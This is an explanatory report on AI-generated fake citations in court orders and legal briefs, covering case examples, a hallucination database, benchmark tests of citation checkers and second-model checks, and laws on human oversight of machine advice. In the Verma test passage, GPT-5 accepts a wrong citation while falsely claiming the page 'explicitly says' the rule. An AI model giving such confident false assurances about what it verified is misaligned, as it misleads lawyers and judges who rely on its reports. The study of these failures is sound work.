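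In the second and more serious Georgia case, Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other offences, asked for a new trial. A judge refused on 12 September 2025 in an order that a prosecutor had largely written. The prosecutor later admitted using AI for the order and the briefs behind it without checking the citations. *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, refers to nine citations in the order that were fictitious or did not support the point. The prosecutor then identified twelve more in the trial court briefs.

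The justices raised the fake citations themselves at oral argument in March 2026. They suspended the prosecutor from appearing before them for six months, vacated the order and told the trial court to write the next one without help from either side. Payne still had no decision on the merits of the appeal. A month before the argument, Georgia's chief justice had said that fake citations do relatively little harm "so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. A judge who had tried to read these cases would have found at once that they didn't exist.

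In June 2026, Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed another draft order that a trial judge had signed, this time in a race discrimination case against a school district. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer wrote the order, which relied on at least one invented case. The court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge had missed the errors and sent part of the case back.

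A California appeals court reached the opposite result in a dispute over visits to a dog. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the ex-wife's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases. The ex-husband's lawyer copied them into the draft order without checking them, and the trial court approved it. The ex-husband objected only after appealing, and the ex-wife's lawyer replied that both cases were "valid, published precedents", adding further citation details and a description of each. The appeals court upheld the order against the ex-husband, holding that he had lost the right to complain, partly because his side had submitted it.

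That rule makes some sense, because a party who could save an objection for the appeal would have little reason to raise it in the trial court. But it leaves all the checking to the person the false citation hurts, and makes that person suffer for a lawyer's oversight.

The trial judges in these cases may not have shown automation bias. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft is trusting the lawyer, and may not know that a machine wrote it. Judges were signing lawyers' drafts long before AI, but this was safer when lawyers would normally do nothing worse than overstate what a real case held, because a judge who knew the area might notice.

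### Judges and arbitrators elsewhere

Some judges have used AI tools themselves. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator about using ChatGPT for research, and an order the judge drafted cited two nonexistent cases, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

Two cases from outside the United States appear in a database of AI hallucinations kept by Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. In April 2026, Québec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that had relied on nonexistent authorities, four of them court decisions. India's Supreme Court was looking into a Mumbai tribunal's order that had put a company into insolvency proceedings. A suspended director's lawyer said that only two of the Supreme Court judgments cited in the order could be verified. In early May, this was still an allegation, and nobody had established that AI was the cause.

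### Who noticed, and how fast

| False material | Who is first known to have objected | Time from order to objection | Time from order to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey: invented quotations | Defence lawyers | 22 days | Shortly after the objection |
| Mississippi: invented parties, quotations and declarations | The state's lawyers | 2 days | 3 days |
| Mississippi: invented case | A news site | 8 days | 15 months |
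| Georgia divorce: two invented cases | The wife | Before July 2024 | At least 11 months |
| Georgia murder case: invented and misused cases | Supreme Court justices | 6 months | Nearly 8 months |
| California dog dispute: two invented cases | The ex-husband's lawyer | During the appeal | Never |

In each of these cases, someone other than the judge who issued the order found the error first. This is partly because a judge who finds a fake citation in a draft deletes it, and no one hears about it. But the table does show who catches the errors that judges miss. Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*, a newsletter on the legal profession, says that opposing counsel usually bring AI errors to a court's attention.

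The Mississippi order is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the same lawyers read both errors in the same document. They noticed at once that it named the wrong parties, as anyone in the case would. It also cited an invented precedent with a plausible name, a volume and page number, and a date, which a person could identify as fake only by looking it up. That citation remained after both the lawyers' objection and the judge's correction.

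Opposing lawyers can catch fake citations only if they check them. Lat describes a federal case in Mississippi, *Withers v. Aberdeen*, in which lawyers on both sides filed briefs with fake cases. In the earlier dog dispute, one side introduced fake cases, the other repeated them and the court adopted them, although the second lawyer and the court may never have used an AI tool.

### Counting the cases

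Charlotin's database, the main attempt at a count, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill AI (2026), a company blog that quotes the database, reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

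Most entries concern people who appear before judges. The 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, covering about two weeks, break down as follows.

| Who used the false material | Entries |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 28 |
| Lawyers | 18 |
| Judges (including one who signed a prosecutor's draft) | 2 |
| Arbitrators | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

Two entries out of 50 are too few to estimate how many entries in the whole database are about judges. The same share of the whole database would be nearly 90 entries, but even if the 50 were a random sample, the true share could be anything from under 1% to about 14%. They are not a random sample, because they all come from two particular weeks.

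If judges and litigants made the same number of errors, there would still be far fewer entries for judges. When a litigant cites a fake case in a filing, the opponent and the judge can both object, and the judge can record the error in a ruling that same month. A fake case in a judge's own ruling is usually recorded only if someone appeals or persuades the judge to admit the error.

Three of the 50 entries named tools made for legal research: two LexisNexis products and CoCounsel. That fits the Stanford tests, in which retrieving real documents reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them. We can't calculate an error rate for these products from the entries, because nobody knows how many filings used them without trouble.

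The database's growth is just as hard to interpret. More people were using AI in 2026, but judges had also learned to look for fake citations, and more readers were sending Charlotin examples. The count could therefore have risen even if the error rate per filing fell.

### The errors that nobody records

Charlotin suspects there are "many, many, many more" cases that courts and parties prefer not to address because they are embarrassing (Michigan Public, 2025). Some errors also go unrecorded because nobody finds them.

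Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a citation is invented, which is how a news site could catch one in Mississippi. Finding a misreading of a witness's testimony in an order takes longer, because someone must compare the order with the transcript. Only someone who already knows that a letter exists can notice that it was overlooked, because the order won't mention it.

Suppose that AI tools put an invented case into ten rulings and a misread fact into forty. If lawyers spot 80% of the invented cases and 5% of the misread facts, the public record of these errors will contain eight invented cases and two misread facts. A reader would conclude that invented cases were four times as common as misread facts, when they were actually a quarter as common.

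The 80% and 5% are made up, but the database is skewed in the same direction. Of the 50 entries from spring 2026, 47 involved case law and only three involved exhibits or submissions. The database has no category for a document that the machine left out.

Invented facts do get caught when they are blatant enough. In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer US$5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* reports that the lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". An invented witness is fairly easy to catch because the name is missing from the transcript. The error would have been much harder to spot if the summary had given a real police officer's evidence but left out the officer's doubts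 about the identification.

Even a person who finds a misread fact may be unable to do much about it. Losing parties often complain that the judge misunderstood the evidence, so the complaint doesn't stand out, and the person making it may have no way of knowing that a machine was involved. Appeal courts also tend to defer to trial judges on facts. In the Georgia divorce, the appeal court had no transcript of the hearing, so it would normally have presumed that the trial judge was right. The wife overcame that presumption only because the two cases cited in the order did not exist. If the order had cited real cases but misread her evidence about how easily her husband could have found her, it would probably still stand.

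## Tests of ways to catch machine errors

A news site found the invented case in the Mississippi order. Researchers have tested several checks that do not depend on someone noticing an error by chance. Some run on the document, and others change how a person works with the advice. Machine advice can state something false, leave out a fact, apply a rule where an exception applies, or sound more certain than is justified. Most of the tested checks deal with false statements.

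### Software that checks citations

The simplest software looks up each cited case in a database. More advanced tools use a language model to compare the text of the opinion with the claims in the brief.

Newer models still invent cases, so courts still need such tools. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These rates exclude real cases that the model misdescribed, but the researchers based the prompts on filings that had contained fake citations, so ordinary requests may go wrong less often.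 The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

To test the checking tools, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They added 300 model-written summaries of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. In the full set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations were false. The tools could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows the percentage of errors that two of the tools found.

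| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100 | 100 |
| Real citation with another case's name | 100 | 100 |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2 | 78.6 |
| Misdescribed holding | 83.2 | 60.3 |
| Wrong page number | 52.8 | 18.9 |

GPT-5 found the most errors of any tool, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found 62.8% of the errors when it ran the Opus 4.8 model, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

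Poor access to case law explains some of these mistakes. Many opinions on CourtListener lack the official page numbers, which makes a wrong page hard to detect. The test also included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating searches that had already failed. A court with a commercial database and a larger computing budget could probably do better. Despite these problems, the tool found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

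### How many warnings are right

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were false, which is far more than a judge would normally see. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on this figure:

share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is the share of false citations that the tool flags, f is the share of genuine citations that it flags by mistake, and p is the share of all citations that are false. Liu and colleagues do not report an overall f, but it can be estimated from their other figures. With p at 24.6%, f must be about 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code to match the observed shares of correct flags. The estimates are rough because the researchers counted flagged passages, and one citation can have several. The table applies these estimates to 1,000 citations.

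| False citations | Tool | False ones flagged | Genuine ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | GPT-5 | 42 | 380 | 10% |
| 50 (5%) | Claude Code | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 10 (1%) | GPT-5 | 8 | 396 | 2% |
| 10 (1%) | Claude Code | 6 | 64 | 9% |

Both values of p are realistic for an unchecked AI draft, since GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed 6.57% of its citations and the best GPT-4o release did so with 1.23%. At 1%, a clerk who followed up every GPT-5 flag would open about 400 of 1,000 cases to find eight of the ten errors. That is less work than opening all of them, but a flagged citation is only about twice as likely to be false as an average one, so the clerk may reasonably start to ignore the warnings. With Claude Code's flags, the clerk would open only 70 cases but miss four errors.

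A plain database lookup largely avoids this trade-off for invented cases, because it finds almost every real case if the database is complete. So it makes sense to run the lookup first and use a language model only on the citations that pass.

### Checking what the cited page says

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on US court opinions and legal briefs. It removed the problem of access by giving the models the text of the cited page. When Verma replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

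In one example, a brief quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, and cited a case about a Trump casino. The altered citation pointed to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted it, and its explanation wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined included a similar false assurance. A lawyer who read the explanation without opening the page would probably become more confident in the bad citation.

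An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. Telling GPT-5 to check the page more strictly raised its detection rate on court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%. These figures may slightly understate the models' performance, because another page of the same case sometimes supports the claim too. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample disagreed with the test's labels 12% to 16% of the time.

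Models also have more trouble detecting claims about something a decision never mentions than claims the decision contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those about something it never mentioned. Accepting some of the latter is defensible. For example, one decision cited a traffic offence by its section number, and several models accepted a claim that described the offence in plain English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted only 3.7% of the claims about something the decision never mentioned, though the researchers had also used it to help build the test.

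All these tools check for false statements about the law, so they can pass an answer that misses an exception. In the earlier Veterans Affairs example, a tool that compared the answer with the cited paragraph would pass the answer, because the exception is in the next paragraph.

### A second model as a check

A court could instead ask two models the same question and accept the answer only when they agree. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the models had to choose which of five short statements described what that case decided. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

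Most models chose a statement even when none was right. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six ordinary language models, did so in 37.8% of these items, and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. Demir then paired Gemini with pplx-decider, a cheap model from Perplexity that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The results below come from 3,720 items.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, accepted only if the second model agrees |
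|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |

For every 100 questions, the second model prevented nine wrong citations and caused about ten needless reviews. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation could end up in a judgment, and the second model added only about 1% to the cost. But "needless review" covers only the items where the right statement was on the list. A person would also have to look at the other items on which the models disagreed, which Demir counts as successes. Gemini was also wrong unusually often, because nearly a third of the items had no right statement. If wrong answers were rarer, there would be more needless reviews for each one caught, as with citation flags.

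The gain is smaller because the two models often make the same mistakes. When Gemini chose a wrong statement, the second model chose the same one about half the time. The second model was wrong on 27% of all items, and each item had five wrong options. If its errors were unrelated to Gemini's, it would have repeated Gemini's mistake only about 5% of the time, and wrong citations would have fallen to around 1%.

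Shared errors are common elsewhere too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A court that buys its second model from another vendor therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

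Adding more models does not necessarily help. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If each model were right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

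Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and in the New York test, all seven models failed on only eight of the 3,396 claims. So disagreement between models is a useful sign that a person should check the answer, even though a vote among the models is a poor way to choose it.

Agreement between models is least informative when they share the same tendency. Katz and Zamir found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all applied legal rules more rigidly than people did, so a second model would probably confirm a decision that missed an exception. Two models that read the same file will also both lack any facts the file leaves out.

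### Making people think before they accept advice

The remaining checks try to make the person more alert. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to keep people from accepting an AI's advice too quickly. One made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. They compared these designs with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

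| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three interrupting designs | 27% | 57% |

Interrupting people more than tripled the share who answered correctly despite wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people given no advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because interrupted people also rejected more good advice. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people answered about 67% of those correctly with an interrupting design and 72% without one. If the same rates held for a tool that was wrong only 5% of the time, interrupting people would lower overall accuracy by almost four percentage points. A court might still prefer to interrupt people if the errors this prevented were much more serious than the errors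 it caused.

The three interrupting designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best. Participants also tended to like the more effective designs less, which matters where judges can choose not to use a tool.

The evidence from tasks closer to a judge's work is less encouraging. In the Spanish experiment on guilt, judging before seeing the AI's assessment improved people's first answers but did not clearly improve their final ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task much more like a bail decision than choosing an ingredient is. Three interrupting designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

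### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation may let the reader spot faulty reasoning without revealing that the AI missed a fact. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient in the photograph. The explanation gave each suggested replacement's carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour, so someone who read only the explanation could not discover the mistake. A language model's memo has the same weakness if it gives good reasons based on an incomplete summary.

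*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A link that opens the cited opinion at the relevant sentence probably meets this condition, but three paragraphs of fluent legal reasoning probably do not, because the judge would have to read the cases to test them. Links are also of little use for catching omissions, since a memo does not link to documents it leaves out.

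Stated confidence is meant to address poor calibration directly. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, a figure for its confidence. Adding the figure made no significant difference, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Such figures may also be misleading. In a pilot with 1,000 of the citation questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to state its confidence in each answer. When none of the statements was correct but the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

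Rejecting every answer for which the model's confidence was below 90% reduced wrong choices about as much as letting a second model veto answers. But a court could find the right cut-off only by testing the model on questions with known answers, and might have to repeat the tests after each update. The cut-off would also let through the model's most confident errors.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

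A clerk who has checked 200 accurate summaries has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Airport security has a similar problem, so its software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A court could likewise tell staff that it puts errors in a few summaries, record whether they notice, and correct the errors before any judge relies on those summaries.

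There does not seem to be a trial of this with judges or court staff, and the indirect evidence is weak and mixed. The Indian law students who had come across several fake citations reported checking more carefully, but some students in the simulated flights followed every false instruction.

Planting errors also helps measure how many errors reviewers miss, whether or not it makes them more alert. Suppose a court plants 20 errors and a clerk catches 12 of them, along with six genuine ones. If planted and genuine errors are equally hard to spot, the clerk catches about 60% of errors, so there were probably about ten genuine ones, of which the clerk missed four. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a court would need to pool results from many clerks. The estimate will also understate how many errors clerks miss if the planted errors are cruder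 than the genuine ones.

This method can also test for omissions, which the citation tools don't check for. The court could leave the hospital letter out of a summary but keep it in the file, and see whether anyone notices. It could also omit a good-cause exception from a draft order. The Pakistani training with JudgeGPT included practice in checking citations. Planted errors would show whether judges who took such a course catch more mistakes afterwards.

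### The fact that never reached the file

None of these checks helps if a relevant document, such as the hospital letter, was never filed. The citation tool and the second model work only from the filed documents, and so does a judge who forms a view before seeing the score. A planted error tests only whether a clerk compares the summary with the file.

The defendant is the person most likely to know about the missing letter and can mention it at a hearing, but first has to know that it matters. A defendant who is told only that the software rated them as high risk has almost nothing to answer. If they are told that it counted a missed court date on 3 March, they can reply that they were in hospital that day. The American Arbitration Association already lets the parties correct its system's summaries in a similar way.

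The evidence that hearings supply such facts is indirect. Welfare recipients and sub-postmasters knew that the machine's figures were wrong long before the authorities admitted it. The Pennsylvania parole interviews give some reason for doubt, because they did not help predict who would fail. But those interviewers were rating a whole person, whereas a defendant who disputes a missed court date raises one point that somebody can check. Scheduling a hearing also does not guarantee that anyone will ask about such facts, as the mid-Atlantic bail cases show.

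Hearing the parties can also reveal an exception. The woman whose appeal was a day late can tell the court that its own letter gave her the wrong date, even if she doesn't know this is a legal argument. She may need help to explain it clearly, and some people in her position will be frightened, speak another language or fail to attend. Others will invent excuses, so the court still has to check what they say.

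A court could test all this at little cost. Before the hearing, it could give a randomly chosen half of defendants a plain list of the recorded facts behind their score and ask them whether anything is wrong or missing. Researchers could then count how many corrections prove true and check whether the judge's decision changes in those cases.

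## What the law requires of judges, lawyers and officials who use machine advice

Most legal rules on machine advice make a particular person responsible for reviewing the output and for the result. This is a simpler safeguard than the ones researchers have tested. In December 2026 some of these rules were binding, some were only guidance, and the EU's most detailed rules had not yet started to apply.

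### The EU law that names automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places heavy duties on those who develop or use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a system's developer, called the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions automation bias by name. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court or agency using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

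The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is easier than reducing it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen, although adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in the simulated cockpit. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a law article, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can't shorten a judge's list of cases for the morning. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but no such rule for courts. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

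A tool is high-risk if its intended purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives as examples software that drafts judgments and software that reads the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply. Keyword search engines are not high-risk, and neither are tools that build a chronology from the evidence, because they only organise material. Excluding chronology tools is debatable, since a chronology that leaves out a hospital stay can mislead a judge as badly as a poor draft. The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft does not address. That exemption seems sensible, because few other checks look for omissions.

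Under draft guidelines that the Commission published for comment in May 2026, a court cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a judge approve everything. Datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site, explains that the guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft leaves out tools that lawyers use for their own work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

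The EU AI Act may not cover some of the simplest systems. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

None of the high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but an amending regulation in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for courts, benefit agencies and other listed uses. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the postponement was due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A tool already on the market by the new date gets a further grace period unless its design changes significantly. Under the Act as passed in 2024, that period ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

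Once the duties apply, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

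### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers simple automated rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An EU benefits agency that sent out debt notices with no human involvement would normally need such a law.

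An official might try to get around the word "solely" by clicking "approve" on every case. European data regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not disclose how it weighted the information behind it, and said that its customers made the decisions. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap in which SCHUFA owed no explanation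 because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

Deference to a machine matters legally under this reasoning, because the more consistently officials follow a score, the closer the score comes to being the decision, though the CJEU set no percentage at which that happens. The Wisconsin court officials often departed from the bail score, so they do not much resemble the German banks. The Catalan prison officials resemble the banks more, because they reportedly almost never disagreed with their risk tool, though they may have reached the same view independently. A separate EU directive with a similar ban covers criminal courts and prisons, so SCHUFA would be persuasive there but not decisive.

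In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. Such an explanation could help people notice a fact that the score leaves out.

The GDPR gives data regulators no power over courts acting in their judicial role, so a litigant who thinks a judge broke Article 22 would normally have to appeal. Companies that break the same article face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

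The Commission has proposed changing Article 22. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and will now negotiate the final law (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The text that the CJEU interpreted stays in force until those talks produce a final law.

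### A secret score at sentencing

The leading American case on risk scores reached nearly the opposite result on secrecy. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that nobody could challenge a score if the tool's developer would not reveal how it weighted the facts.

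In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the defendant's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may help the judge assess whether the person can live safely under supervision, but it may not settle that question. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn that the tool's weights are secret, that the score describes groups of offenders, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The report must also state that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its developers had not designed it for sentencing.

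The requirement for independent reasons is easy to meet. A serious offence and a long record can justify many different sentences, so a judge who gave six years instead of four because of the score could sincerely point to the offence and record as the reasons. The trial judge in *Loomis* said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but a judge who had not noticed the score's influence would say the same thing.

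The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the answers and records used to calculate his score. Such a check would let a defendant correct a wrong entry, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not show that the tool gives too much weight to a correct one. A judge who ignores the court's limits on using the score risks having the sentence overturned on appeal. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

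### What judges must check and disclose

Language models have produced a newer set of rules, written mainly for judges who use them in research or drafting.

| Rules | Status | What the judge must check | Does the judge have to tell the parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance (July 2025) | Advisory | All AI-generated content, independently | The judge should consider it |
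| England and Wales, judicial guidance (October 2025) | Advisory | The accuracy of anything from an AI tool before relying on it | Generally no |
| Colombia, judgment T-323 (2024) | Constitutional precedent | The reliability of the information the tool supplies | Yes |

The federal guidance warns judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and encourages each court to write its own policy. The English guidance holds judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts careful use of AI for summaries and administrative work but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis.

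Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes a stricter policy in New York's state courts. The policy binds every judge and court employee and treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. The courts' technology division must also approve each tool, but approval means only that the tool is technologically safe, not that it performs any particular task well.

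The Colombian case began in 2023, when a judge in Cartagena ruled that a health insurer had to cover costs for a child with autism. The judge asked ChatGPT several legal questions and printed its answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning about the facts, the evidence or the outcome, and that judges must be open about using it and verify its answers. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024.

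The insurer in that case could read ChatGPT's answers and dispute them, whereas an English litigant may never learn that the judge used a chatbot. The English position follows tradition, since judges have never had to list the books they consulted or describe their conversations with clerks. But a chatbot is more likely than a clerk to invent a precedent, so a litigant who knows that the judge used a chatbot has a reason to look up every case cited.

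Judges who speak openly about AI can also attract criticism. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an aid in a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes the passage. The appeals court was not certain that the judge had been discussing the case under appeal, but it warned that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The remark created no new duty to check or disclose anything, and judges who read it may well conclude that it is safer not to discuss their use of AI.

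### Why lawyers face harsher penalties than judges

American lawyers have long had a duty to check what they file. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model ethics rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512, which advises lawyers to understand a tool's limits and to verify its output as far as the tool and the task require. The opinion is advisory, but state rules and court rules carry penalties. Since June 2026 New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they reviewed it carefully and that it contains no invented material. Williams points out that the rule applies equally to people without lawyers, who have no training in reviewing filings.

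A California bill, SB 574, would go further by banning any citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. It would also forbid arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The state Senate passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, but that did not yet make it law.

A lawyer who cites fake cases in a court filing can face a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, suspension or a complaint to the licensing body. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London said such lawyers could also be held in contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referred to the police. Courts have often imposed the milder penalties, such as the fines and the six-month suspension described earlier.

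A judge who signs an order that cites the same fake cases usually faces none of this. The higher court cancels the order and sometimes gives the case to another judge. Judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a US federal judge, and a judicial council can censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning new cases. But the law allows complaints to be dismissed if they directly concern the merits of a ruling. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

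Most of this protection is justified, because if governments or angry litigants could have judges fined for mistakes, they could punish unpopular decisions by calling them mistakes. The argument for protection is much weaker when a judge fails to look up a citation, because whether a case exists is not a matter of judicial opinion. A disciplinary body could penalise a judge for signing an unchecked order without ruling on who should have won. As things stand, a judge's error mainly hurts the parties, who have to argue the case again.

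### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with online workers described earlier, reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and override it when they should, while most of the research suggests people cannot do this reliably.

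Green's second objection is that such policies make bad tools look acceptable. An agency that buys an inaccurate or unfair algorithm can defend it by saying that an official always has the last word. If the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency can blame that official for not catching it, and the people who chose the tool escape criticism.

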